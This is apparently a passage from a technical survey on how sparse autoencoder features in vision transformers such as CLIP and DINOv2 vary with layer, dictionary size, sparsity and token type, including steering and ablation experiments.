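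Zaigrajew and colleagues expect levels with a small *k* to capture coarse concepts and levels with a larger *k* to add detail, but the toy layer is a counterexample. Twelve subtype features reconstruct everything at *k* = 1 and at every larger *k*, so the loss doesn't favour group features. Restricting *k* alone doesn't rule out this solution, though restricting the dictionary size at the first level does.

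*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead. An ordinary SAE scores all features at once, based on the original activation. The new one, MP-SAE, uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the feature whose direction matches the remainder best.
3. Subtract that feature's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps.

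If the dictionary contains separate group and subtype directions, MP-SAE's first step removes "dog" from a simplified spaniel activation, leaving only what distinguishes the spaniel from other dogs for the second step. The researchers tested MP-SAE on synthetic data with eleven parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Two standard SAEs merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the relationships between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both when siblings were slightly or moderately similar, but its results also worsened when they were very similar.

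For real image models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* covers only the final layer of SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP), DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised ViT. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations better than the other SAEs at the same sparsity, and each further step can only reduce its error. A researcher comparing layers could therefore train dictionaries of equal size at every depth, then add steps until each reached the same FVU, without retraining. With a TopK SAE, changing *k* after training can make the reconstruction worse.

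### Monosemanticity by layer, size and sparsity

Pach and colleagues also come closest to varying all three factors in one study. They trained SAEs on the CLS token at layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of a large CLIP model with 24 layers, and on its final output, which a linear map computes from the last layer. They used six dictionary sizes, from 1 to 64 times the width of the layer. For each feature, they measured how similar the images that activate it are to one another:

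$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2. (The published formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights, but that would keep every sparse feature's score far below the reported maximum of 1.) When people compared the top images of two features, their judgment of which set was more focused matched the score in 79% of cases.

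This measure, the monosemanticity score, depends on a feature's breadth as well as its clarity. A feature for close-up pictures of koalas scores 0.9. A feature for the colour red could be just as clear and still score low, because DINOv2's embeddings of a red car and a strawberry have little similarity. Of the four measures of granularity, class specificity is the closest to this score.

The table shows the average score for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep an average of *k* features active instead of exactly *k*. All of them have *k* = 20. The percentage in brackets is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses.

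| Layer | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.03 (25%) | 0.04 (25%) | 0.04 (25%) | 0.03 (25%) | 0.03 (25%) | 0.03 (27%) |
| 17 | 0.05 (30%) | 0.07 (28%) | 0.08 (27%) | 0.07 (27%) | 0.07 (27%) | 0.06 (28%) |
| 22 | 0.14 (31%) | 0.18 (27%) | 0.20 (25%) | 0.21 (24%) | 0.21 (23%) | 0.17 (23%) |
| 23 | 0.15 (33%) | 0.18 (29%) | 0.20 (26%) | 0.21 (25%) | 0.20 (24%) | 0.17 (23%) |
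| Output | 0.12 (30%) | 0.17 (25%) | 0.19 (23%) | 0.19 (22%) | 0.16 (21%) | 0.13 (21%) |

The layer matters more than the dictionary size here. Although the sizes differ by a factor of 64, every dictionary at layer 11 averages 0.04 or less, and every dictionary at layer 22 averages 0.14 or more. At most layers, the average rises with dictionary size at first, then falls at the largest size. The Matryoshka SAEs in the same study scored somewhat higher at most sizes, and they also scored higher at layer 22 than at layer 11.

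The effect of dictionary size on error also varies with depth. At layer 11, a larger dictionary doesn't reduce the error, as if only the second term of the scaling law were left. At layers 22 and 23, it removes more than a quarter of the error. The late layers evidently contain more structure that a larger dictionary can represent separately.

At 64 times the width, the best feature in every layer's SAE scores 1.00. A dictionary with 65,536 features is likely to include some that respond only to a few nearly identical pictures, which is enough for a perfect score. The lowest scores also fall as the dictionary grows. A few high-scoring features from a large dictionary are therefore weak evidence about the layer they come from.

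Pach and colleagues varied *k* only at the final output, using a Matryoshka SAE:

| *k* | Average score | Variance missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 25% |

(The caption gives a dictionary of 16 times the width, but the *k* = 20 row matches the paper's other results for a dictionary of the same width as the output.) The average falls by 0.30 as *k* goes from 1 to 50, which is more than the full range across layers and sizes in the previous table. With *k* = 50, the output has about the same average as layer 17 with *k* = 20. If two studies use different values of *k*, their averages could easily differ by more than the effect of depth.

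Klotz and colleagues found that the average of this score over features hardly differed between trained SAEs, an SAE with random weights, and random activations. Part of the increase with depth might therefore not come from what the SAEs learned. A late layer places images of the same class close together, so even a random direction may pick out fairly similar images. Scoring an untrained SAE at each layer would show how much of the increase occurs without training. The earliest layer in the study, layer 11, is also about halfway through the network, so there are no results for the early layers, where other experiments found mostly colours and lines.

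The increase may also come at different depths in different models. In SigLIP, with similarity measured by CLIP, the average for BatchTopK SAEs was between 0.50 and 0.54 at layers 11, 16 and 21, and at least 0.60 at the last layer. Single neurons averaged 0.48, so most of the increase came near the last layer.

Klotz and colleagues developed tests that distinguish trained from untrained SAEs. One used an image generator to change a single attribute in a photograph, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched on or off. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the final embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better, but beyond a certain size their features generally responded less reliably to the edited images. For TopK SAEs on bird photographs, reliability peaked at a small dictionary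 size and then dropped sharply. The best size varied with the dataset and type of SAE, so a size that suits one layer may not suit another.

### Fixed settings or equal errors

Researchers can compare layers by using the same *f* and *k* throughout, as Järve and colleagues did, or by adjusting the settings until the errors are similar, as in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. In the toy example, if one layer has subtype directions of length 0.5, every feature after the third removes 1.7% of the squared length, so reaching an error of 5% takes nine features, for example one for a whole group and eight for subtypes. If a second layer has subtype directions of length 0.1, three group features already bring the error below 5%. Matching the errors would therefore produce mostly subtype features in the first layer and only group features in the second, although both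 layers distinguish the same twelve subtypes. Using three features in both would produce only group features and hide how much more strongly the first layer encodes the subtypes.

In real transformers, it generally takes more features to reconstruct deeper layers with the same error. Matching layers on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) therefore tends to give deeper layers larger dictionaries, which encourages feature splitting and can make late features look more class-specific. Using the same dictionary size and sparsity at every layer can make late features look less class-specific if a late layer represents more than its dictionary can hold. A trend is more convincing if it appears under both designs.

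The move from colours to objects passes this test, although the evidence is uneven. The hand-labelled features that showed it came from SAEs with an FVU below 0.15, while those in *VisualScratchpad* came from SAEs of equal size. Because 0.15 is an upper limit, even the first set of SAEs may not have had equal errors.

The results of Pach and colleagues allow a rough comparison of class specificity across layers, both with fixed settings and with similar reconstruction error. With a dictionary of four times the width and *k* = 20, the average score rises from 0.04 at layer 11 to 0.20 at layer 22. Among SAEs that all miss about 25% of the variance, the scores are 0.04 at layer 11 (four times the width), 0.20 at layer 22 (four times), 0.21 at layer 23 (eight times) and 0.17 at the output (twice). The increase from the middle of the network to its last layers is therefore not simply due to dictionary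 size or reconstruction error, though it may partly reflect how any direction in a late layer sorts images. It also contrasts with the ImageNet result of Järve and colleagues, whose smaller dictionary allowed more features per image.

These studies still leave gaps, because none of them measures granularity while varying the layer, dictionary size and *k* together:

| Study | Layers | Dictionary size | *k* | Main measure |
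|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | All | Varied | Varied | Reconstruction; semantic level for one SAE per layer |
| Järve and colleagues | All | Fixed | Fixed | Class specificity |
| Pach and colleagues | Middle to last | Varied | Varied at the output only | Similarity of activating images |
| Klotz and colleagues | Final embedding | Varied | Varied | Agreement with human labels |

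They don't show whether a larger dictionary at an early layer would split colours into shades or uncover parts of objects, or whether a smaller *k* would remove colour features from a late layer. They also don't measure how these settings affect the spatial extent of features. The sweep over *f* and *k* in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* produced SAEs that could help answer such questions. Labelling 200 features for each combination of three layers, three dictionary sizes and three values of *k* would take 5,400 annotations, fewer than the 6,600 the researchers made for one SAE per layer.

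## Token type and spatial scope within one layer of CLIP and DINOv2

Studies of depth in transformers differ in both their SAE settings and the tokens they use. Järve and colleagues trained SAEs only on the CLS token, while *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used every token. The choice of tokens can also affect granularity, because tokens in the same layer may contain very different information.

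### The CLS token starts empty

A patch token contains the colours of its patch from the start. The CLS token enters the first block as the same learned vector for every image, so it can get information about a particular image only through attention.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared how many SAE features are active in patch tokens and in the CLS token. They used a CLIP model with 12 layers (numbered from 0) and 49 patches per image, and trained SAEs with 49,152 features on each layer. Patch tokens had roughly 300 to 700 active features, with more near the centre of the image than at the edges, even in the last layer. The CLS token had few active features in the early layers and many more from about layers 6–7 onwards.

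Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a paper about their software toolkit, list results for further SAEs on the same model:

| Layer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features, average over all tokens | 1,111 | 2,054 | 1,954 | 1,688 | 1,534 | 1,405 |
| Active features, CLS token | 40 | 78 | 229 | 494 | 1,053 | 1,189 |
| Share of features that ever activate (CLS-only SAE, *k* = 64) | 47% | 5% | 22% | 66% | 99% | 98% |

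The SAEs in the first two rows were trained on all tokens, with the same sparsity penalty at these six layers, and explained about 98% of the variance at each. The difference between the rows is more informative than the absolute numbers, which depend heavily on the penalty. In one part of layer 1, for example, reducing the penalty tenfold raised the average number of active features from 250 to 1,479.

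The third row comes from separate SAEs trained only on CLS tokens. Except at layer 0, these SAEs used only a small part of the dictionary in early layers and nearly all of it in late layers.

The number of features active per image can be misleading without the number that ever activate. In another set of CLS-only SAEs, the number active per image fell from 935 at layer 0 to 386 at layer 11. But only about 2,100 features ever activated at layer 0, so the average one was active for 44% of images and hardly distinguished them. At layer 11, nearly all 49,152 features activated at some point, each for less than 1% of images on average.

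Joseph and colleagues suggest that information moves from the patches to the CLS token, which would therefore need a larger *k* in later layers. The evidence that patch tokens lose information is weaker. In SAEs for patch tokens only, the share of features that ever activated was 100% at layer 0 and 56% at layer 11, but 45% at layer 1 and 100% at layer 10. The sparsity penalties differed greatly between these layers.

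DINOv2's CLS token also starts with little information about the image. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE and a linear classifier on the CLS token at each of the model's 40 layers. In early layers, the SAE easily reconstructed the token with few active features, and the classifier couldn't identify the image's class. In deeper layers, the classifier improved and the reconstruction got worse.

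Olson and colleagues conclude that the early CLS token contains no information. This may go slightly too far, because a classifier for ImageNet classes could miss something like overall brightness. But a token that is so easy to reconstruct probably varies little between images. (One sentence in their discussion describes early layers as matching the class hierarchy better, which contradicts their results.)

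A study that looks only at CLS tokens can find few concepts in an early layer even when that layer's patch tokens represent many colours and edges. If the concepts in such a study change with depth, part of that change may come from information reaching the CLS token, rather than from a change in the concepts that the layer as a whole represents.

### Patch tokens that hold information about the whole image

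Some patch tokens come to resemble the CLS token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that 2.37% of the output patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most had a norm below 100. These outlier tokens usually appear in uniform backgrounds, on patches that look like their neighbours. In the largest model, they begin to stand out around layer 15 of 40. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes have them, but base-sized versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, have them too, so model size isn't the only factor.

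Darcet and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict different properties from a single token:

| What the decoder predicts | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
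| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

Outlier tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Their advantage on ImageNet is only three points here, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) reports a larger one in a smaller DINOv2 model, where outlier tokens scored 84.5% and a token from the centre of the image scored 73.3%.

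Darcet and colleagues think that large models learn to store image-level information in the tokens of redundant patches. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that represent no patch, the outliers disappeared.

A feature active on an outlier token can depend on far more of the image than that token's patch. For example, a feature active on a patch of empty sky may represent the type of aircraft elsewhere in the photograph.

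In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, Jiang and colleagues traced outliers to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. They could move an outlier almost anywhere in the image by copying the activations of such neurons to another patch.

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) looked for an earlier cause in a 24-layer DINOv2. The patches that later became outliers first attended heavily to the CLS token, which received 40% of their attention at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18–20.

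Ma and colleagues then stopped all patch tokens from attending to the CLS token. The average norm of the outliers fell from 523 to 124, while that of other background patches fell only from 54 to 49. Information from the CLS token therefore contributes to the outliers' high norms, but it can't be the only cause, because their norms were still more than twice those of other background patches.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, reached a different conclusion about what outliers contain. They trained SAEs on high-norm patch tokens at layer 8 of the small DINOv2 and found mostly features for texture and background. However, these tokens may not be outliers, because Darcet and colleagues saw none in a model of that size, and Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% with the highest norms. Varma and colleagues also had a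 language model label each feature from the patches that activated it most. If those patches lie in the background, the labels will describe background even if the tokens contain something else.

### Shifting the picture by one patch

Outliers are also unstable. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from each image, the second shifted one patch right and one patch down. CLIP-B/16 divides each crop into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, so the two crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. Only the positions of those patches and the strip of image around them differ.

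This small change moved many outliers. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far, on average, the CLS token's attention over the shared patches in one crop would have to move to match its attention in the other. In CLIP-B/16, this distance was 5.4 patches for attention to outliers and 2.5 for attention to other tokens. In a larger CLIP model, the gap persisted for shifts of up to six patches.

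Ro and colleagues used the same idea to measure the scope of individual SAE features, meaning how much of the image a feature draws evidence from. This is one side of spatial extent. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and recorded where it was active in both crops. The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{K\,(p-s)\sqrt{2}}\;\sum_{m=1}^{K}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\,M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

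Here $K$ is the number of images, $p$ is the number of patches along one side of a crop, and $s$ is the shift in patches. $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the feature's activation maps for the shared part of the two crops of image $m$, each rescaled to sum to 1. Dividing by the diagonal of the shared grid, $(p-s)\sqrt{2}$, makes models with different grids comparable.

For CLIP-B/16, the diagonal is 13√2, or about 18.4 patches. A feature that stays on a dog's ear in both crops scores 0. If a feature shifts three patches across and four down, the distance is five patches and the score is 5/18.4 = 0.27.

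The scores formed one large peak near zero and smaller peaks further up. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between them for each model and called the features below it local and those above it global. For CLIP-B/16 the threshold was 0.14, or an average movement of about 2.6 patches. These are the results for SAEs on the patch tokens of the final layer, with an expansion factor of 32 and an average of 30 active features per token:

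| Model | Local features | Global features | Global share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

A single layer therefore contains thousands of features of each kind. But the proportions may reflect the SAE as much as the layer. If 2% of tokens have ten times the norm of the others, they account for about two thirds of the total squared norm. Unless training rescales the tokens, minimising squared error strongly favours reconstructing these tokens well. The CLIP-B/16 results fit this, with an FVU of 0.02 for outlier tokens and 0.10 for all tokens.

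The CDS also measures scope only indirectly. A "beach scene" feature that is equally active on every patch would score 0 and count as local, even if it depends on the whole picture. A feature for a fixed position on the grid would also count as local. When the crop shifts, the feature moves by one patch diagonally relative to the picture, which gives a score of only 1/13, or 0.08, in CLIP-B/16.

In practice, a high score seems mainly to identify features of outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, global features account for about 5% of the combined activation of local and global features on ordinary tokens, and about 89% on outliers. In the examples Ro and colleagues show, local features respond to recognisable objects or attributes, while global features are more diffuse and often harder to name. A feature with a large spatial extent evidently doesn't always represent a clear, high-level concept.

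### Removing local or global features

To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted that group's part of the SAE reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained new linear decoders for three tasks. The first was ImageNet classification from the average of all patch tokens. The second was segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel and is scored by the mean IoU over all labels (mIoU), in per cent. The third was estimating each pixel's distance from the camera, where a lower error is better.

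| Model | Features removed | Classification (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Distance (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | Global | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | Local | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | Global | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | Local | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
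| | Global | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | Local | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the local features roughly halved the segmentation score in the first two models, while removing the global ones made little difference. The pattern was similar in base-sized versions of DINOv2, SigLIP2 and the supervised model DeiT3. In base-sized DINOv2, for example, the score fell from 25.26 to 15.47 without the local features and rose to 26.11 without the global ones.

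Part of this contrast arises because ordinary patch tokens in CLIP-B/16 have mostly local features active. Removing the global features hardly changes these tokens, while removing the local ones takes away most of what the SAE detected in them. The local group is also more than twice as large, and the study doesn't report a comparison with random groups of the same size. In the distance task, the decoder also received the unaltered CLS token, which could have made up for lost global features.

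CLIP-L/14-336px, which takes larger input images, is an exception in classification. Removing its local features raised accuracy from 80.69% to 82.89%, higher than the accuracy after removing its global features. Ro and colleagues suggest that global features may become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution. Consistent with the effect of model size, the accuracy lost by removing local features generally shrank as DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3 models grew.

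The split between the two groups is also less clear in this model. Its local features are much more active on outlier tokens than those of the other two CLIP models, apparently because the outliers share features with ordinary background patches. Removing "local" features may therefore remove a lot of background from the average that the classifier uses.

### What different tasks use from the same dictionary

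The features in one layer also differ in what they are useful for. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the tokens of a base-sized DINOv2 with four registers. Each token activated eight features on average, and the reconstruction explained over 88% of the variance. The paper required each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, to make the dictionary more stable between runs.

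They then measured how much linear decoders for three tasks relied on each feature. A feature's importance is its average contribution to an output, much as in the ResNet50 study. They calculated this by multiplying the feature's average activation by its entry in $DW^{\top}$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $W$ contains the decoder's weights.

Classification used the largest share of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth estimation, which is the same task as predicting distance. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because classification has more outputs. The tasks also relied on different kinds of features:

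| Task | Important features | Where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Objects, parts and "Elsewhere" features | On the object, or everywhere except on it |
| Segmentation | Borders | Along the outlines of objects |
| Depth estimation | Perspective lines, shadows, changes in fine detail | Where these cues occur |

"Elsewhere" features were among the three most important for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats. An "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits is active on tokens across much of the image around a rabbit, but not on the rabbit itself. Masking the rabbit removes this activation, so the feature depends on the rabbit even though it looks like a background feature. It is also more class-specific than a feature for grass would be. Since its activation stays in place when the crop moves slightly, it could also get a low CDS.

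The border features show that a late layer can contain concepts that cover only a small area of an image. The 50 most important features for segmentation were all active along contours, such as the edges of animal ears or towers. They resemble the edge features expected in early layers, but finding an object's outline may take far more computation than finding any change in brightness.

To study depth estimation, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from images, for example by blurring shadows, and measured how the 100 most important features responded. The features fell into three groups, although some responded to a mixture of cues. Depth cues have no obvious place on a scale from colour to object, so a study that sorted this layer's features by semantic level might well miss what these features have in common.

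### Features tied to a position or token type

Fel and colleagues also used entropy, as they did for class specificity, to measure how evenly each feature's activation was spread over the 261 token positions (256 patches, four registers and the CLS token). The maximum is log 261, or about 5.6. Most features had high entropy, so they could appear almost anywhere in an image.

Some low-entropy features responded to a region of the grid, such as the left side or the bottom. Three position features, for left, right and bottom, were active throughout the dataset, while most other features in the dictionary were active only occasionally. A network's late representations therefore still contain information about position, alongside objects and borders.

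Only one feature was active exclusively on the CLS token. It was active for every image and seems to identify the token rather than describe the image. The CLS token may still contain other concepts, because a feature for dogs, for example, wouldn't count as exclusive if it were active on both CLS and patch tokens.

Hundreds of features were active only on register tokens. The illustrated ones respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. These features have the widest possible spatial scope, but they don't fit naturally on the scale from textures to objects and are probably not very class-specific.

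Varma and colleagues instead found that register features in the small DINOv2 formed groups with high-level meanings. They used every register feature from their layer 8 SAE, including any that patch tokens might share, while Fel and colleagues singled out features that never appeared on other tokens. Both results could therefore be right if registers share features for object categories with other tokens and also have their own features for properties of the photograph.

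## Intervening on concepts at different depths

Most of the evidence so far comes from looking at what activates a feature. An intervention changes the feature's activation and then runs the rest of the network, which tests whether the network uses the concept at that layer. The layer where a concept is easiest to recognise may not be the best place to change it, because every later layer processes the change.

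### Steering CLIP towards a word

Joseph and colleagues used their SAEs to steer the 12-layer CLIP model. For each image, CLIP gave a probability to each of 5,000 candidate words. The researchers set one feature's activation to a fixed strength across the image and measured how these probabilities changed. With the sum over words written out, the steerability of feature $f$ is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

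where $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after steering. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words that had almost none before, the score is about $1/n$. Steerability therefore resembles class specificity, but it describes a feature's effect on the output instead of the images that activate it. It can also be high for a less interesting reason. If CLIP gave one word a probability of 0.5 and steering merely destroys that prediction, the loss alone adds 0.25 to the score.

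Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to spreading the probability over fewer than ten words. At layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features passed, and about 100 moved all the probability onto a single word. A "dragon" feature did this, while an "apache" feature spread the probability over words related to helicopters. Across the deeper layers, 10–15% of features and a similar share of neurons were steerable.

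The SAE features reached more concepts in total than the neurons did. A quarter of the features at layer 11 reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. But the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so each feature adds fewer words on average.

### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and written words

The same researchers then tested whether removing a concept could correct CLIP's mistakes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, CLIP had to classify gender without being misled by blond hair. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto other backgrounds, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds without relying on the water or land behind them.

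At each layer, the intervention set to zero the features that were more active on average when the misleading attribute was present. The required difference in activation was chosen in two ways, both using validation images. The strict version had to maximise both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of class and attribute that CLIP classifies least accurately. The relaxed version allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4% to improve accuracy on the worst one. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy, in per cent, for the best SAE at each layer.

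| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 77.8 | 77.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 0 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.7 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| 7 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
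| 8 | 81.1 | 85.6 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
| 9 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 11 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 22.4 | 23.8 |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that middle layers separate concepts best. The strict CelebA results support this only weakly. The percentages fit a worst group of 180 images, so the gain at layers 7 and 8 is six images, and their lead over layer 11 is one image. The relaxed results are clearer, with a gain of 16 images at layer 9, while removing random features never gained more than two. But layer 9 is about four fifths of the way through the network. The table also reports only the best of up to five SAEs per layer, which makes a lucky result more likely.

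The relaxed Waterbirds results have the clearest relationship with depth. The gains are largest between layers 3 and 6 and almost disappear from layer 9 onwards. The percentages are consistent with a group of 642 images, which would mean that intervening at layer 5 leads CLIP to classify 91 more of them correctly. Even then, it misclassifies nearly two thirds of the group.

The researchers suggest that diffuse concepts such as backgrounds are easiest to separate in earlier layers, before the network entangles them with other features, and that local ones such as blond hair are easier to separate later. This would reverse the usual expectation that spatially larger concepts are best separated in later layers. Two attributes from two datasets can't establish such a rule, especially since the attributes differ in much more than size.

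A third test used typographic attacks, in which a written word in the picture misleads CLIP. The researchers set 495 of the 49,152 features to zero, and accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79% on three benchmarks. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 percentage points. The test shows that a late edit can still reduce a concept's influence, but it covered only the last layer, so it does not show whether editing a middle layer would work better. CLIP's output depends only on the CLS token after the last block, so the edit must have worked by changing that token, which summarizes the whole image.

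### Replacing MLP outputs with sparse features

An edit can also cause unintended damage. For example, if a researcher replaces activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the reconstruction error also changes the network. A study that replaced part of CLIP altogether shows more clearly how much such errors matter at different depths.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained sparse substitutes for CLIP's MLPs. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder can also use features from earlier layers:

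$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W_{\text{dec}}^{i \to j}$$

Here $z_i$ is the sparse code computed from the input to the MLP in layer $i$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{i \to j}$ maps that code to its contribution to the output in layer $j$. The expansion factor was 16 at every layer, and the TopK versions had 128 active features per token.

The researchers replaced the MLP outputs from a chosen layer up to the last one, for the CLS token only, the patch tokens only, or both. These are the accuracies for CLIP-B/32 with one of the TopK versions:

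| Accuracy (%) | No replacement | Layers 10–11 | Layers 7–11 | Layers 3–11 | Layers 0–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLS token | 61.65 | 61.39 | 61.86 | 61.69 | 61.74 |
| CIFAR-100, patch tokens | 61.65 | 61.25 | 61.69 | 54.20 | 51.12 |
| ImageNet-100, CLS token | 80.42 | 80.72 | 80.72 | 80.78 | 80.86 |
| ImageNet-100, patch tokens | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.18 | 75.26 | 68.74 |

Replacing the CLS token's MLP outputs hardly affects accuracy at any depth. This is a fairly easy test, because the patch tokens keep their original MLPs and the CLS token can still receive information from them through attention. Replacing the patch tokens' MLP outputs lowers accuracy in early layers but not in late ones.

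Poor reconstruction of the early layers can't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, the transcoder explained at least 96% of the variance at layers 0 and 11, but only about 86% around layers 7–9, where replacement didn't reduce accuracy. An early error passes through more layers and can grow along the way. But replacements that start earlier also replace more layers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Extending the replacement from layer 7 back to layer 3 lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on ImageNet-100, and extending it from layer 3 back to layer 0 lowered it by a further 3.1 and 6.5. Replacing one layer at a time would give a fairer comparison.

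Predictions can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. In further tests on CIFAR-100, replacing layers 7–11 for patch tokens left accuracy almost unchanged but changed the predicted class of 15% of images. Replacing layers 10–11 changed it for 2.5%.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also calculated how much each layer's features contributed to later outputs. For patch tokens, most of the contribution came from the same layer, while for the CLS token it was spread over many earlier layers. These contributions describe the transcoder and may not match how CLIP computes the outputs. Ordinary transcoders, which use only one layer, preserved accuracy about equally well, so cross-layer connections aren't needed for that. The calculation could also attribute information to an early feature when the residual stream has carried the same information to the later MLP.

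### How researchers choose a layer

Researchers often choose a layer for its recognisable features and then do all their edits there. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim and colleagues corrected wrong answers from LLaVA-Next, a language model that receives image features from CLIP's layer 22. They edited features only at layer 18 of 24, which they had chosen for objects. In one case, LLaVA-Next wrongly answered that an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting. Removing features for wheelchairs and sitting changed the answer to "standing", but this took two rounds because related features remained after the first. Such cases show that edits at layer 18 can work, but the researchers didn't try the same edits at other layers.

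*CLIP-Scope?*, a post that announced SAEs for eight layers of a vision transformer, argues for using layer 20 rather than layer 22, which earlier work used more often. In its preliminary analysis, features at layer 20 seemed the most monosemantic in an automated interpretability test, and they were also active most often. Pach and colleagues found almost identical monosemanticity scores at layers 22 and 23 of CLIP, so differences between neighbouring late layers may be small. Even if a feature is easy to explain, changing it may not be useful.

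An older study used a more systematic criterion. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trained linear classifiers to detect chosen concepts at several layers of six convolutional networks. They trained each classifier 15 times from different starting conditions. Stability was the product of separability (how well the classifiers told the concept from the others, as an F1 score) and consistency (the average similarity of their directions). These are the results for stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet50, with activations averaged over all positions:

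| Residual block (of 16) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Consistency | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Stability | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

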